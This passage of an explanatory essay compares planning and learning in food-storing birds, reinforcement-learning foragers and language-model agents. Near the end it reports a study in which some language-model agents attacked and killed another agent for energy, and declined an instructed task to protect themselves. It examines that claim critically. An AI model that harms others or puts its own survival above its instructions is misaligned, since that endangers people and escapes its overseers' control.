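A jay that compensates for past shortages should store most in room B. A planner that has noticed both cycles should store in A, where it will next go hungry, or in A and C. The jays spread their food fairly evenly. In the statistical comparison, an even spread had a 72% probability, compared with 16% for the better version of the compensatory caching hypothesis and 0.2% for the best version of the planning hypothesis. A variant with two kinds of food also favoured neither explanation.

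This result doesn't settle what Raby's jays were doing. Each version tested only six birds, once each, and in the two-food version one bird stored nothing and another stored a single item. The visits lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours. Following a three-day cycle and a two-day cycle at once is also much harder than remembering which of two rooms never has breakfast. The experiment makes a large effect of either kind unlikely under these conditions, and Amodio and colleagues called for repeats of their own study and Raby's.

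### Planning compared with learning in 28 experiments

A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food temporarily loses interest in it but still wants others. In further experiments, Correia and colleagues (2007) and Cheke and Clayton (2012) used this to make jays want one food when caching and another when recovering their caches. The birds tended to store the food they would want later, even when they had little desire for it at the time.

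According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected to the claim that scrub-jays anticipate a future desire, arguing that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. Memory could also explain the behavior. These experiments had several rounds, so a jay that recovered a useful item could remember having stored it and do the same next time, without looking ahead.

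Brea and colleagues compared explanations of this kind across 28 published experiments, 11 of which concerned planning. Their main model uses model-free learning, in which rewards directly change the tendency to act. In model-based learning, by contrast, an animal learns to predict what each action will lead to and uses those predictions to choose. The simulated bird has separate levels of hunger for different foods and remembers what it stored, where and how long ago. It becomes more likely to cache in a tray after recovering good food there, and less likely after finding rotten food or nothing.

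Brea and colleagues also simulated a bird that records past events and replays them to work out where to store its food. It did no better than the model-free bird. When they removed the learning from the model-free bird but kept its memory and hunger, its performance worsened only in the planning experiments. So a bird must adjust where it stores food to produce these results, but it need not imagine the future.

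When the simulated experiments used as many birds as the original studies, the main model reproduced the outcome of the most relevant statistical tests in about half of them. With ten times as many birds, it did so in 85 to 90%, which suggests that many of the failures came from small samples. Brea and colleagues gave the model a good deal of freedom by tuning its settings separately for each experiment, because a single set could not capture how much the experiments differed. The comparison with the planning model is still informative, since that model had the same freedom and its extra mechanisms brought no improvement.

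### Moving food after being watched

Scrub-jays that cache in front of another bird often return when they are alone and move the food. Van der Vaart and colleagues showed in a simulation that stress and faulty memory could produce this re-caching, although it looks like a plan to prevent theft, made by a bird that knows what its rival saw.

Their virtual bird prefers to cache far from onlookers, a habit it supposedly learned earlier. Being watched makes it stressed, and stress makes it dig up some of its worms immediately and bury them again. It therefore remembers burying worms in several places that are now empty. When it returns alone, it searches those places and finds nothing. If $A_u$ is the combined strength of its memories of failed searches in a tray and $A_s$ that of its successful ones, it moves the next worm it finds there when

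$$\frac{A_u}{A_u + A_s} > 0.6.$$

If the memories are equally strong, three failures and one success give 0.75, so the bird moves the worm. One failure and one success give 0.5, so it leaves the worm where it is.

The virtual birds moved more food after being watched than after caching alone, as real jays had in an experiment by Emery and Clayton. They also moved more after being watched by a dominant bird than by a subordinate one. They moved a larger share of the food from trays near the onlooker, because those trays held fewer worms and so produced more failed searches. When they returned, they had no memory of who had watched them, or even of being watched.

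The simulation predicted, among other things, that any cause of stress, including missing food, should make a jay store more. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this with eight jays. The birds stored an average of about 14 peanuts in a tray, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. When the jays got the empty tray back along with 40 more peanuts, they stored no more than they did after getting back a tray they had never been able to fill. However, they put a smaller share of their peanuts in the emptied tray, so they had apparently noticed that the food was gone.

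In another experiment, Thom and Clayton let the jays cache in a single tray twice, once while watched and once in private. The birds later took out a larger share of the peanuts they had stored while watched than of those they had stored in private. The simulation can't easily explain this, because stress from failed searches should make the birds equally likely to take out neighbouring peanuts, whichever session they came from.

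These results count strongly against the stress model as van der Vaart and colleagues built it, but they don't establish that jays understand what other birds know. A jay might remember feeling uneasy while burying a particular peanut and move that one, an explanation van der Vaart and colleagues had suggested for a related finding. The evidence on protecting stores also varies between species. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding of information* (2024) notes that later work failed to replicate some of the findings in Eurasian jays.

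### Ravens and the value of a stone

Ravens don't depend on tools in the wild, so an inherited storing routine can't easily explain why a raven would keep a tool for later. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) trained ravens to drop a stone into an apparatus for food, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. The ravens also learned that several other objects were useless. In the tests, a raven chose one of several objects and could use it only after 15 minutes, or in one experiment after 17 hours. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than chance, even when a small, immediate food reward was also on offer. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly.

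Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learner that can't imagine any outcome. The model resembles some of the reinforcement learning methods that AI researchers use. It stores two kinds of value: $v$, the value of doing something to an object, and $w$, the value of simply encountering an object or situation. After an animal meets situation $S$, does $B$ and arrives in situation $S'$, both values shift towards the value of $S'$:

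$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B}), \qquad \Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S).$$

Here $u$ is an inborn value, such as that of food, and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. The second equation matters most because it lets value spread backwards. The apparatus becomes valuable because food follows it, and picking up a stone then becomes valuable because it leads to the apparatus.

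In Lind's simulations, $\alpha$ was 0.2, the food was worth 6 and every action started with a value of 1. Ignoring the small costs he attached to actions, eight rewarded training trials raise the value of the apparatus to 4.99 and the value of picking up a stone to 3.15. Five unrewarded trials lower the value of picking up a useless object to 0.33. The model chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^v$, so with one stone and three useless objects, it picks the stone

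$$\frac{e^{3.15}}{e^{3.15} + 3e^{0.33}} \approx 85\%$$

of the time. After 35 training trials, which is how many the ravens had with the bottle cap, the figure is about 99%. If only food itself can strengthen an action, the value of picking up the stone falls to 0.17 after eight trials, because no food arrives at that moment, and the model picks it only 22% of the time.

The same mechanism explains how a raven could turn down a small reward. Lind gave the small reward a value of 2, and a bottle cap is worth nearly 6 after enough training. The raven already finds the bottle cap more attractive, so it doesn't have to resist temptation for the sake of the future. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* shows that a similar model can also learn to wait, if waiting regularly leads to something that has acquired value.

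The simulations matched the main patterns in the raven data, although the ravens did better with the stone than the simulations predicted. They also reproduced the lower success of bonobos and orangutans in a similar study by Mulcahy and Call (2006). The apes had less training and had not learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. Lind couldn't make an exact comparison because nobody knew how much the animals valued each object at the start. His results show that learned values are enough to explain the choices, but they don't show that the ravens used them.

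Osvath and Kabadayi replied to other critics of their study that ravens do plan flexibly, which they defined as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inborn predisposition. Lind pointed out that his model meets this definition, even though it can't simulate a future event. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "planning" means. If it means comparing predicted outcomes, Lind's learner doesn't plan, and the experiment doesn't show that the ravens do. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study of chimpanzees and orangutans, similarly concedes that after so much training, the apes may have chosen an item just because rewards had made it attractive.

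*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* describes a more demanding test. Crows watched an experimenter set up one of several devices and later chose a tool for it. Three of the four crows tested changed their choice according to the device they had seen, which a fixed value for each tool can't explain. But a bird could still succeed without predicting anything, by remembering the last device it saw and preferring the tool that rewards had linked to it. Five other crows had failed the initial training, so the four tested may not be typical.

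### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In the raven study, correct choices kept earning food throughout the tests, so the birds could continue learning. Lind recommended testing without rewards, which would stop new learning but preserve the values learned in training.

A more revealing test would change the conditions after training and record the animal's first choice. Suppose a raven has learned that it can get equal rewards by using a stone in the apparatus or giving a person a bottle cap. The raven then visits the apparatus several times without a stone and sees that it is broken. Later, in another room, it chooses between a stone and a bottle cap. In Lind's model, the visits lower the value of the apparatus but not the value of picking up a stone, which changes only when the raven picks one up and experiences what follows. The model therefore predicts no preference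 on the first choice. A planner would work out that the stone is now useless and take the bottle cap.

Repeated trials would spoil the test, because after a few wasted stones the simple learner would change its behaviour too. A correct first choice would rule out a learner that updates only from direct experience, but the raven may still have replayed old memories after seeing the broken apparatus, which could have lowered the stone's value before the choice.

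A similar change would improve the breakfast experiment. After several mornings in each room, the jays would find once that breakfast had moved to the other room, and would then have a single chance to cache. Compensatory caching would still favour the room that had been empty more often, while a planner that took the move to be permanent would cache in the room that used to have breakfast. The jays would have to notice only one change, which is much easier than following two cycles.

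### Routines that misfire

An animal that stores food by routine should sometimes continue when the routine no longer helps. The mice that bite out acorn embryos may be an example. In the same enclosure experiment, Korean field mice removed the embryo from only about 8% of the acorns. They pruned the young root from nearly 40%, but 80% of the acorns with pruned roots still germinated, so pruning usually fails to stop an acorn sprouting. It may still be useful if it slows the loss of nutrients for long enough, or if the mouse eats the root, but the germination test couldn't detect either benefit.

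Experience seems to change where a scrub-jay stores its food more readily than whether it stores any. In an experiment by de Kort and colleagues (2007), jays whose food kept disappearing from their favourite tray stopped using it, while jays that recovered their food continued. But scrub-jays will keep caching even when they get no reward from recovery.

The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described a more rigid routine in solitary wasps, which stock a nest with prey for their young. Even a small change around a wasp while she stocked her nest could disrupt the whole sequence. Gerard Baerends later showed that the sequence is largely inborn. When the nest is undisturbed, the routine provides food for larvae that will need it after their mother has gone.

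## Neural networks trained to forage: does near-optimal intake require a world model?

Training artificial neural networks to forage is a good way to find out whether near-optimal foraging needs a world model, which is a learned way to predict how the surroundings will change and what each action will lead to. Researchers can record every number inside a network, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a raven's brain while it chooses a stone. They can also change some of those numbers and run the same situation again, and they know every reward the network has received.

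*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers apply the term "world model" to both learned simulators and video generators, and that even a set of learned reactions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that last sense, every successful forager has a world model, so there is nothing to investigate. The question of whether near-optimal intake requires one is only interesting if the term means something inside the system that produces predictions, whether engineers built it in or it emerged during training.

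### How reward tunes a network

A neural network takes numbers as input, such as the distance and colour of the objects ahead, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability of each possible action. Its adjustable weights, often millions of them, determine how it converts one into the other. The weights start out random, so an untrained agent moves about aimlessly.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. In many methods, a second output, called the critic, supplies the expectation. Suppose the critic predicts 10 units of future reward, and the agent leaves a patch and then collects 12. The update makes leaving slightly more likely in similar situations and raises the critic's estimate. After millions of updates, the agent may leave patches at sensible times without a built-in definition of a patch. This is model-free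 learning, and Lind's simulated raven learned in broadly the same way.

Many foraging networks are also recurrent, meaning they carry some numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next. This memory lets an agent respond to a long journey it has just made even after training, when the weights no longer change.

### Twelve agents and two patches

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, gave model-free agents a problem close to the one in the marginal value theorem. Each agent moved around a flat simulated world with two dome-shaped patches. It received a small reward for each step it spent inside a patch, and the reward fell by about 1% a step. When the agent entered one patch, the other refilled. Patches darkened from white to black as their reward fell, so the agent could tell the current reward from the colour.

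The researchers trained 12 recurrent agents for 120 million steps each, with patches 5 to 12 metres apart in every episode, and then tested them at 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres. On average, the agents stayed in a patch for 121.7 steps and travelled for 57.7 steps to reach the next. They stayed nearly 10 steps longer for each extra metre between patches. Great tits and starlings also stay longer when travel takes longer.

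The agents also stayed too long, by an average of 15.8 steps. But Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best time to leave from each agent's own average reward, not from the highest average it could have achieved. An agent that forages badly has a low average, so its calculated leaving time is later than a perfect forager's. If every journey took 57.7 steps, the best stay according to the theorem would be about 91 steps, and the agents would have overstayed by roughly 30.

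Even that is a cheap mistake. A forager that always stayed 122 steps instead of 91 would lose only about 2% of its intake. (The agents must have lost more than this, because their stays varied.)

### An optimum for a forager that discounts

The training method encouraged the agents to linger in a patch. Most reinforcement learning multiplies each future reward by a discount factor for every step of delay, which keeps the sum of future rewards finite and makes learning more stable. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. The agent therefore undervalues a refilled patch, as an impatient animal would.

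The theorem can be adapted to such a forager. Suppose that a reward $t$ steps away is worth $e^{-\rho t}$ times as much as an immediate one, and let $V$ be the discounted value of everything the forager will earn from its arrival at a fresh patch onwards. Leaving now is worth $e^{-\rho\tau}V$, since the journey takes $\tau$ steps. Staying a moment longer earns the current reward $r$ but postpones all the rest, and each step of postponement costs a fraction $\rho$ of its value. The forager should therefore leave after a stay $T^*$ at which

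$$r(T^*) = \rho\,e^{-\rho\tau}\,V.$$

When $\rho$ is very small, the right-hand side is approximately the average intake rate, as in the marginal value theorem. Heavier discounting lowers it, so the forager stays until the patch is more depleted. The table applies the formula to patches like these, with journeys of 57.7 steps.

| Discount per step | Value of a reward 100 steps away | Best stay | Share of maximum long-run intake |
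|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91 steps | 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 93 steps | 100% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 103 steps | 99.5% |
| 1% | 37% | 118 steps | 98% |

Wispinski and colleagues adjusted the optimum by simulation. For a forager at a given step in a patch, they compared leaving at once with staying one more step, followed in both cases by 5,000 steps of stays and journeys of fixed length. They looked for the length of stay at which the two options were worth the same and which also matched the stays assumed for the future. The agents overstayed this adjusted optimum by an average of 0.9 steps, with a margin of error of about six steps either way, which was not significantly different from zero.

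The average doesn't show the errors at individual distances. The agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 metres, were about right at 10, and left too early at 12. They adjusted to distance in the right direction but not by enough, as a rule tuned mainly to typical distances would.

Discounting is a convincing explanation here because the researchers set it themselves, training three agents at each of four discount factors. Agents that gave later rewards more weight left patches at times closer to the unadjusted optimum, although 12 agents is a small sample for this comparison. With rats and people, researchers have to infer impatience from the same late departures it is supposed to explain. The adjusted figure shows only that the agents were good at the task they were trained on, which was to collect reward soon. Similarly, a starling might be good at maximising efficiency and still bring home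 less food per second.

The agents had no built-in world model, and the task did not obviously require one. The colour of the patch showed the current reward, so an agent could manage with a rule such as "leave when the patch has darkened to a certain shade, and wait for a darker shade when the patches are far apart". It therefore did not have to estimate an intake rate from scattered finds, which Green thought was the real difficulty.

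Recordings from inside the network are compatible with this kind of rule. In one agent, the activity of a memory unit rose faster on visits that ended early, much as brain activity did in Hayden's monkeys, and it rose through a wider range when the patches were farther apart. A running tally would produce both effects. But the correlation with leaving time was weak (−0.12 twenty steps into a visit), and Wispinski and colleagues cautioned that the resemblance does not show that either the agents or the animals use a tally.

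### An agent that learned a world model

In a more recent comparison, world models appear to matter more. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a two-dimensional game with two patches whose reward also fell by about 1% a step. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. They tested three standard learning programs: DreamerV2, which learns a world model, and PPO and R2D2, which are model-free.

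DreamerV2 learned fastest and came close to the leaving times the theorem predicts on all four maps, though it tended to stay slightly too long. PPO improved during training but still wandered between patches and stayed far too long on every map. It stayed longest where the patches were closest, although the theorem predicts the shortest stays there. R2D2 showed no sign of learning. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that "anticipatory capabilities, rather than reward maximization alone," drive efficient patch leaving.

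Their results do not support such a general conclusion. Wispinski and colleagues had already trained model-free agents that left patches at sensible times, so a built-in world model can't be necessary. PPO and R2D2 might also have done badly for ordinary reasons. Nobody tuned the settings of any of the three programs, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings. Each program had only three training runs. The tests used the policy that had scored highest in a training episode, and a policy can score highest by luck.

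The amount of training is probably the biggest difference. The agents in this game trained for 1.5 million steps, or about 1,000 episodes, whereas those in the earlier study had 80 times as many. PPO's score was still rising when training ended. In a third study, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a version of PPO with memory trained for 2,000 times as many steps and learned a much harder foraging task. The studies also differ in their worlds and in what the agents could perceive, and the earlier one used a different learning algorithm (MPO), so none of them isolates the effect of a world model.

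The comparison does support the claim that a world model can save experience, although the finished forager's behaviour doesn't show how long it took to train. *World Models* (2026), a survey, gives this saving as one of the usual reasons for building a world model, since an agent can reuse its real experience through prediction and imagination instead of learning each lesson by trial and error. The typical drawback is model bias, because an agent that practises in a faulty model learns behaviour that fits the model's errors. Learning from 1,000 episodes instead of 80,000 may matter a good deal for an animal that has one season to learn in, or for a robot that wears out.

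Even DreamerV2 is not a clear example of a planner. It used its world model mainly for training, running imagined sequences of 15 steps and adjusting its policy according to the rewards they predicted. By the theorem, the best stays in this game were about 24 steps on the closest map and 40 on the farthest, so a single imagined sequence could not cover a whole visit and the journey after it. The critic had to estimate the rewards beyond the fifteenth step. When Fonseca and colleagues tested the trained agent, the policy chose each action directly. They also ran the model 50 steps ahead and found that it predicted the darkening of the patch and the layout of the map, but the agent did not use these forecasts to choose its actions.

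DreamerV2 simulated outcomes only during training. When foraging, it reacted to its situation as the model-free agents did, but with a better-trained policy and a memory shaped by the world model. It did not use decision-time planning, in which a system compares predicted outcomes at the moment of choice.

Discounting does not justify the long stays of PPO, the model-free agent. With patches this close together, DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995 would lengthen the best stay by less than two steps, and PPO's stays would be worthwhile only under far heavier discounting.

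A fair test would be to train the same network several times with imagined practice and several times without it, tune both versions equally, and continue until neither improved. If the model-free version caught up, the world model would only have sped up learning.

### Can a hidden state foretell where the agent will go?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld, an environment in which memory matters more. Each episode has a new map, a 96-by-96 grid, and the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window of it. The agent must eat cows, which wander and run out locally, drink from lakes, sleep, and keep away from predators. It earns the most reward while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, so it has no incentive to strip a patch bare.

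Trained agents explored a new map in widening loops, then returned by fairly direct routes to patches they had already found. Over 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit, agents favoured patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen many cows. They were less likely to return where they had met predators. A network without memory did much worse and often got stuck circling in small loops. So the agents must have used information about places they could no longer see, although they had no explicit map or list of patches.

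Simmons-Edler and colleagues then tested whether the agent's hidden state could be used to predict its future position. They recorded the 512 numbers of the hidden state at each step and fitted a linear formula, known as a decoder, to estimate where the agent would be a given number of steps later. They fitted it on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. Up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, the decoder was more accurate than a baseline based on how far agents typically move. It did about as well at estimating positions the same number of steps in the past. They took this as evidence of implicit planning.

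But an agent's future can be predictable even if the agent doesn't plan. An observer who could measure the fading response of Waage's wasp would know roughly when she was going to leave the patch, though the wasp has no representation of being anywhere else. As an invented example, suppose an agent roams a grid with no destination but tends to drift back towards its starting point, so that after 50 steps it is on average half as far away as it was. Along one axis, its position typically varies by 20 squares either side of the start. Guessing that it will be in the same place 50 steps later gives a typical error of about 20 squares, while guessing that it will be halfway back gives an error of about 17. The second guess reduces the error by 13% using only the agent's current position and its habits. ForageWorld agents did return to their starting point from time to time, and they spent about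 a quarter of their time asleep, when they are easy to predict.

The training strengthens this doubt because the successful agents had an objective besides reward. At every step, the network was also trained to output its current position relative to the start. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, the decoder did no better than chance for both past and future. Since the objective concerned only the agent's current position, the simplest interpretation is that the decoder found a good record of that position and extrapolated from it.

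It is also possible that an agent can't plan a route to a distant patch without knowing where it is, in which case removing the objective would also remove the plan. Agents trained without the objective did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, which gives this some support. However, they moved in much the same patterns as agents trained with it. If a forager can move in the same way without a decodable future position, the decoded position can't be what produces the movement.

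The revisits are good evidence that memory guides the agent's choices, but not that the agent predicted how each visit would turn out. An agent that only compared stored records, using a rule such as "head for the patch with the most cows seen lately, unless it had predators", would produce a similar table of preferences.

### Changing what a network represents

After decoding a number from an agent's hidden state, researchers can alter the state to change that number and watch what the agent does. If the number only correlates with the agent's decision, changing it should not affect the decision.

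Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, did this with simulated foragers controlled by small, evolved recurrent networks. When the researchers removed all the food patches, the foragers gathered together, and more closely if they had little food stored. Some of the networks' hidden activations tracked the size of the store. When the researchers held these activations at the level for a smaller store, two foragers came together sooner. The activations therefore influence behaviour, much as hunger does. But a signal like hunger is not a plan, so showing that an activation affects behaviour is not enough to show planning. We also need to know what the activation represents.

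The most convincing experiments so far use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by model-free training. The network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move, and its memory has the same grid layout as the board.

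They used a definition of planning that does not assume a built-in world model. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They then looked for evidence of each of these three parts.

The first step was a decoder, as in ForageWorld, but this one made more specific predictions. For each square of the board, it estimated whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction, and whether the agent would step onto the square and from which side. The decoder worked far better from the network's memory than from the board itself, so it was not simply solving the puzzle. Together, the predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

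To watch these paths take shape, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded paths steadily became better at predicting the agent's later moves. In some examples, the network first formed the obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when that route was blocked. It extended paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time.

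Finally, they altered the agent's memory in levels designed with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. For each label, such as "down" or "never", the decoder had supplied a pattern of 32 numbers that pointed towards that label. Without changing the board, they added the pattern for "never" to the memory of squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the memory of the first square on the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

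| Memory layer changed | Agent's route: decoded patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: decoded patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results are strong for the agent's own route but weaker for the box, especially in the first layer. Results from the random patterns varied widely between sets. Still, the decoded patterns steered the agent much more reliably than the random ones in every comparison.

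The intervention shows that the stored route guides the agent, which the ForageWorld decoder could not show. It does not by itself show that the network evaluated the route, because a network that drew a single path by habit and then followed it would also respond to the tampering. The evidence for evaluation is that the network revised bad routes and benefited from extra time. The revisions are weaker evidence than a systematic test would be, because the researchers picked out the examples. The benefit of extra time is stronger evidence, because it appeared at about the same stage of training as the decodable routes.

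*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of network, helps to explain why time matters. It reports that extra steps stop the agent from making a greedy move before its plan has settled on a longer-term solution. The agent even moves back and forth in ordinary play, apparently to gain time. This is hard to explain as a fixed reaction to the board, since the boxes haven't moved in the meantime. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses the network's weights and traces the algorithm to channels that hold a path and filters that extend it.

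These studies make a strong case that a network can learn to plan from reward alone. "Model-free" describes how a network was trained and is a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. The Sokoban network had no explicit world model, yet it seems to have worked out routes before moving. DreamerV2 did learn an explicit world model, but it foraged by direct reaction.

### Whether foraging gives a network reason to plan

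Planning in Sokoban networks does not imply that successful foraging networks probably plan too. In Sokoban, a single push made without foresight can ruin the whole episode. In the world with two patches, staying 30 steps too long reduces intake by only about 2%. Training can strengthen internal planning only to the extent that planning increases reward, and here it would add very little to what a good threshold achieves.

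The Sokoban network's design also favoured planning, with a memory shaped like the board and several rounds of computation per move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in a network playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. If an agent can be told to reach many different states and nearly always chooses its actions well, someone who knows its goals can infer from its choices what it expects each action to do, and so reconstruct its model.

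The theorem does not cover a forager with one fixed goal. The two-patch agents could not be given other goals, such as reaching a particular corner or keeping a patch half full, so an observer can learn little from their choices beyond when they prefer to leave. A simple threshold produces the right choices for their one goal but would be useless for the others. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which the ForageWorld agents could not do. And even if an outsider can reconstruct a model from an agent's choices, the agent does not necessarily use that model to choose.

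As with the ravens, changing the task after training would be a more revealing test. If the two patches ran down twice as fast and journeys still took 57.7 steps, an undiscounted forager should stay about 61 steps, until the reward had fallen to 30% of its starting value, instead of leaving at 40% as before. A forager that had learned to leave at a certain shade would go after about 46 steps. A planner that noticed the faster darkening could work out the new stay on its first visit. It would then leave 15 steps later than the one that relied on shade, but gather only about 2% more.

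## Language-model agents that gather resources

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. An agent built on one runs in a loop. Software gives the model a description of its situation and a list of tools, the model writes a reply, and the software carries out any action the reply contains. The software then adds the result to the description and sends the updated description back to the model. An action might be moving one step across a grid, ordering 200 cans of drink or running a program.

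A language-model agent has habits stored in its weights, as the two-patch agents did, but it can also write out a plan, compare alternatives in words and read its notes at the next step. A written plan is easier to inspect than a hidden state, but the model may write a plan and then ignore it, or act from habit and write a plausible reason. To find out whether the plan matters, researchers would have to change it and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match, as they did with the routes inside the Sokoban network.

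### Habits from text and from training

When people list animals from memory, they tend to name several of one kind, such as farm animals, before moving on to another. Psychologists compare the switch to a forager leaving a patch. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) studied five small language models doing the same task. For four of the models, they estimated which words the model's internal activity favoured before each new animal, and counted how many of the top 25 were animals from the current category that the model hadn't yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch to another category.

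They also found a pattern of activity that grew stronger as a language model worked through a category, much like the running tally in Davidson and El Hady's model. Adding this pattern to one layer of Gemma-2-9B raised the model's switching rate from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 7%.

The prompt only asked for a list of animals, so the models must have learned in training to switch between categories. Switching doesn't require a forecast, because as the likely names in one category run out, a name from another becomes the most likely next word. Leckie and colleagues did not work out when a model ought to switch, so the study doesn't show how well the models time their switches.

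Training an agent with rewards for completing tasks can make it explore less widely. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in three text-based worlds with no task and up to 100 steps to look around, then measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, found 22% on average. Reinforcement learning on tasks in these worlds raised its success rate from 25% to 68% but lowered the share it discovered when exploring to 13%. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model they tested, found nearly 90%.

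The trained agent resembles an animal with a rule tuned to one habitat. It does well in familiar conditions, but its performance dropped sharply when Ye and colleagues moved objects and changed how some of them worked. In many failed runs, it kept repeating an action that had already failed. Agents also rewarded for exploring during training repeated themselves much less and completed slightly more tasks.

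### Gathering energy on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language models a foraging task based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that compete for food on a grid. Their grid measured 30 by 30 squares, and an agent could see only the area around it. Each move used 2 units of energy and standing still used 1. Stepping onto a food source gave the agent 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could keep short notes from their last three steps.

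The experiments used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. In the first experiment, each agent foraged alone for 200 steps. It received a description of its surroundings either as a list of coordinates, such as "food two squares east", or as a map drawn in text characters. Every model gathered two to three times as much energy with the coordinates as with the map. The best, GPT-4.1, gathered nearly 3,000 units, or roughly one food source every three steps.

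A list of coordinates makes a simple rule easy to apply, because the agent can find the nearest food by comparing a few small numbers. With the map, it first has to work out where everything is. The difference may therefore reflect how well the models read text maps rather than how well they forage.

Masumori and Ikegami's only baseline was a random walk, which they used to judge the agents' movement rather than their energy intake. They did not run an optimal forager or a hand-written rule, so nobody knows what share of the possible energy the agents gathered. A rule such as "go to the nearest food you can see, and otherwise keep walking in a straight line" would have been an easy comparison, especially since the original Sugarscape agents followed simple rules. The models moved long distances more often than a random walker, which Masumori and Ikegami took as a sign of goal-directed exploration.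 But a random walker typically gets only about 5 squares from its starting point in 25 steps, while an agent that never turns gets 25 squares away. The long movements therefore show that the agents tended to keep going in one direction, which a very simple rule can also achieve.

An example from a later experiment with many agents shows why their written reasoning needs to be checked against their actions. One agent's list showed ten food sources, the nearest two moves away. The agent wrote that it could "focus on optimizing resource gathering patterns" and then stayed where it was. Its notes from the previous three steps all began with nearly the same sentence about assessing the environment. Going to the nearest source would have used 4 units and gained 50. Masumori and Ikegami report that agents rarely ignored food, so this case may be unusual, but an agent following a nearest-food rule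 would not have made this mistake.

In another experiment, the simulation had two rich areas and a cap on the population. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved like satisficers, although neither group had instructions about how much energy to collect.

### The claim about a survival instinct

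The main evidence for the "survival instinct" in the paper's title comes from two further experiments. In the first, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models did so in half of trials, while the other five models never attacked. In the second, an agent had instructions to collect treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. Four of the eight models obeyed in only a third of trials, although three of those four always obeyed when the path was safe.

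These results are weak evidence for a survival instinct. The prompt did not tell agents to survive, but it did say they would die without energy and could "attack and kill other agents" to get more. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so even this effect is uncertain.

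Avoiding the poison may also have been a sensible reading of the task, since an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. The three models that always obeyed advanced about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that the poison stopped them partway.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival-oriented habits from human writing, but they leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or pattern matching. Their suggestion is plausible, though a model could also produce these actions by continuing a familiar kind of story about scarcity.

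### Three decisions in a robot swarm

*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a hand-written rule. In its simulations, small wheeled robots search an arena for items and carry them to a central zone. The standard controller for this task copies seed-harvester ants. After delivering an item, a robot can return to where it found it, follow a virtual scent trail left by another robot, or search somewhere new.

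In the standard controller, the chance of returning to the last site depends on $c$, the number of items the robot detected there:

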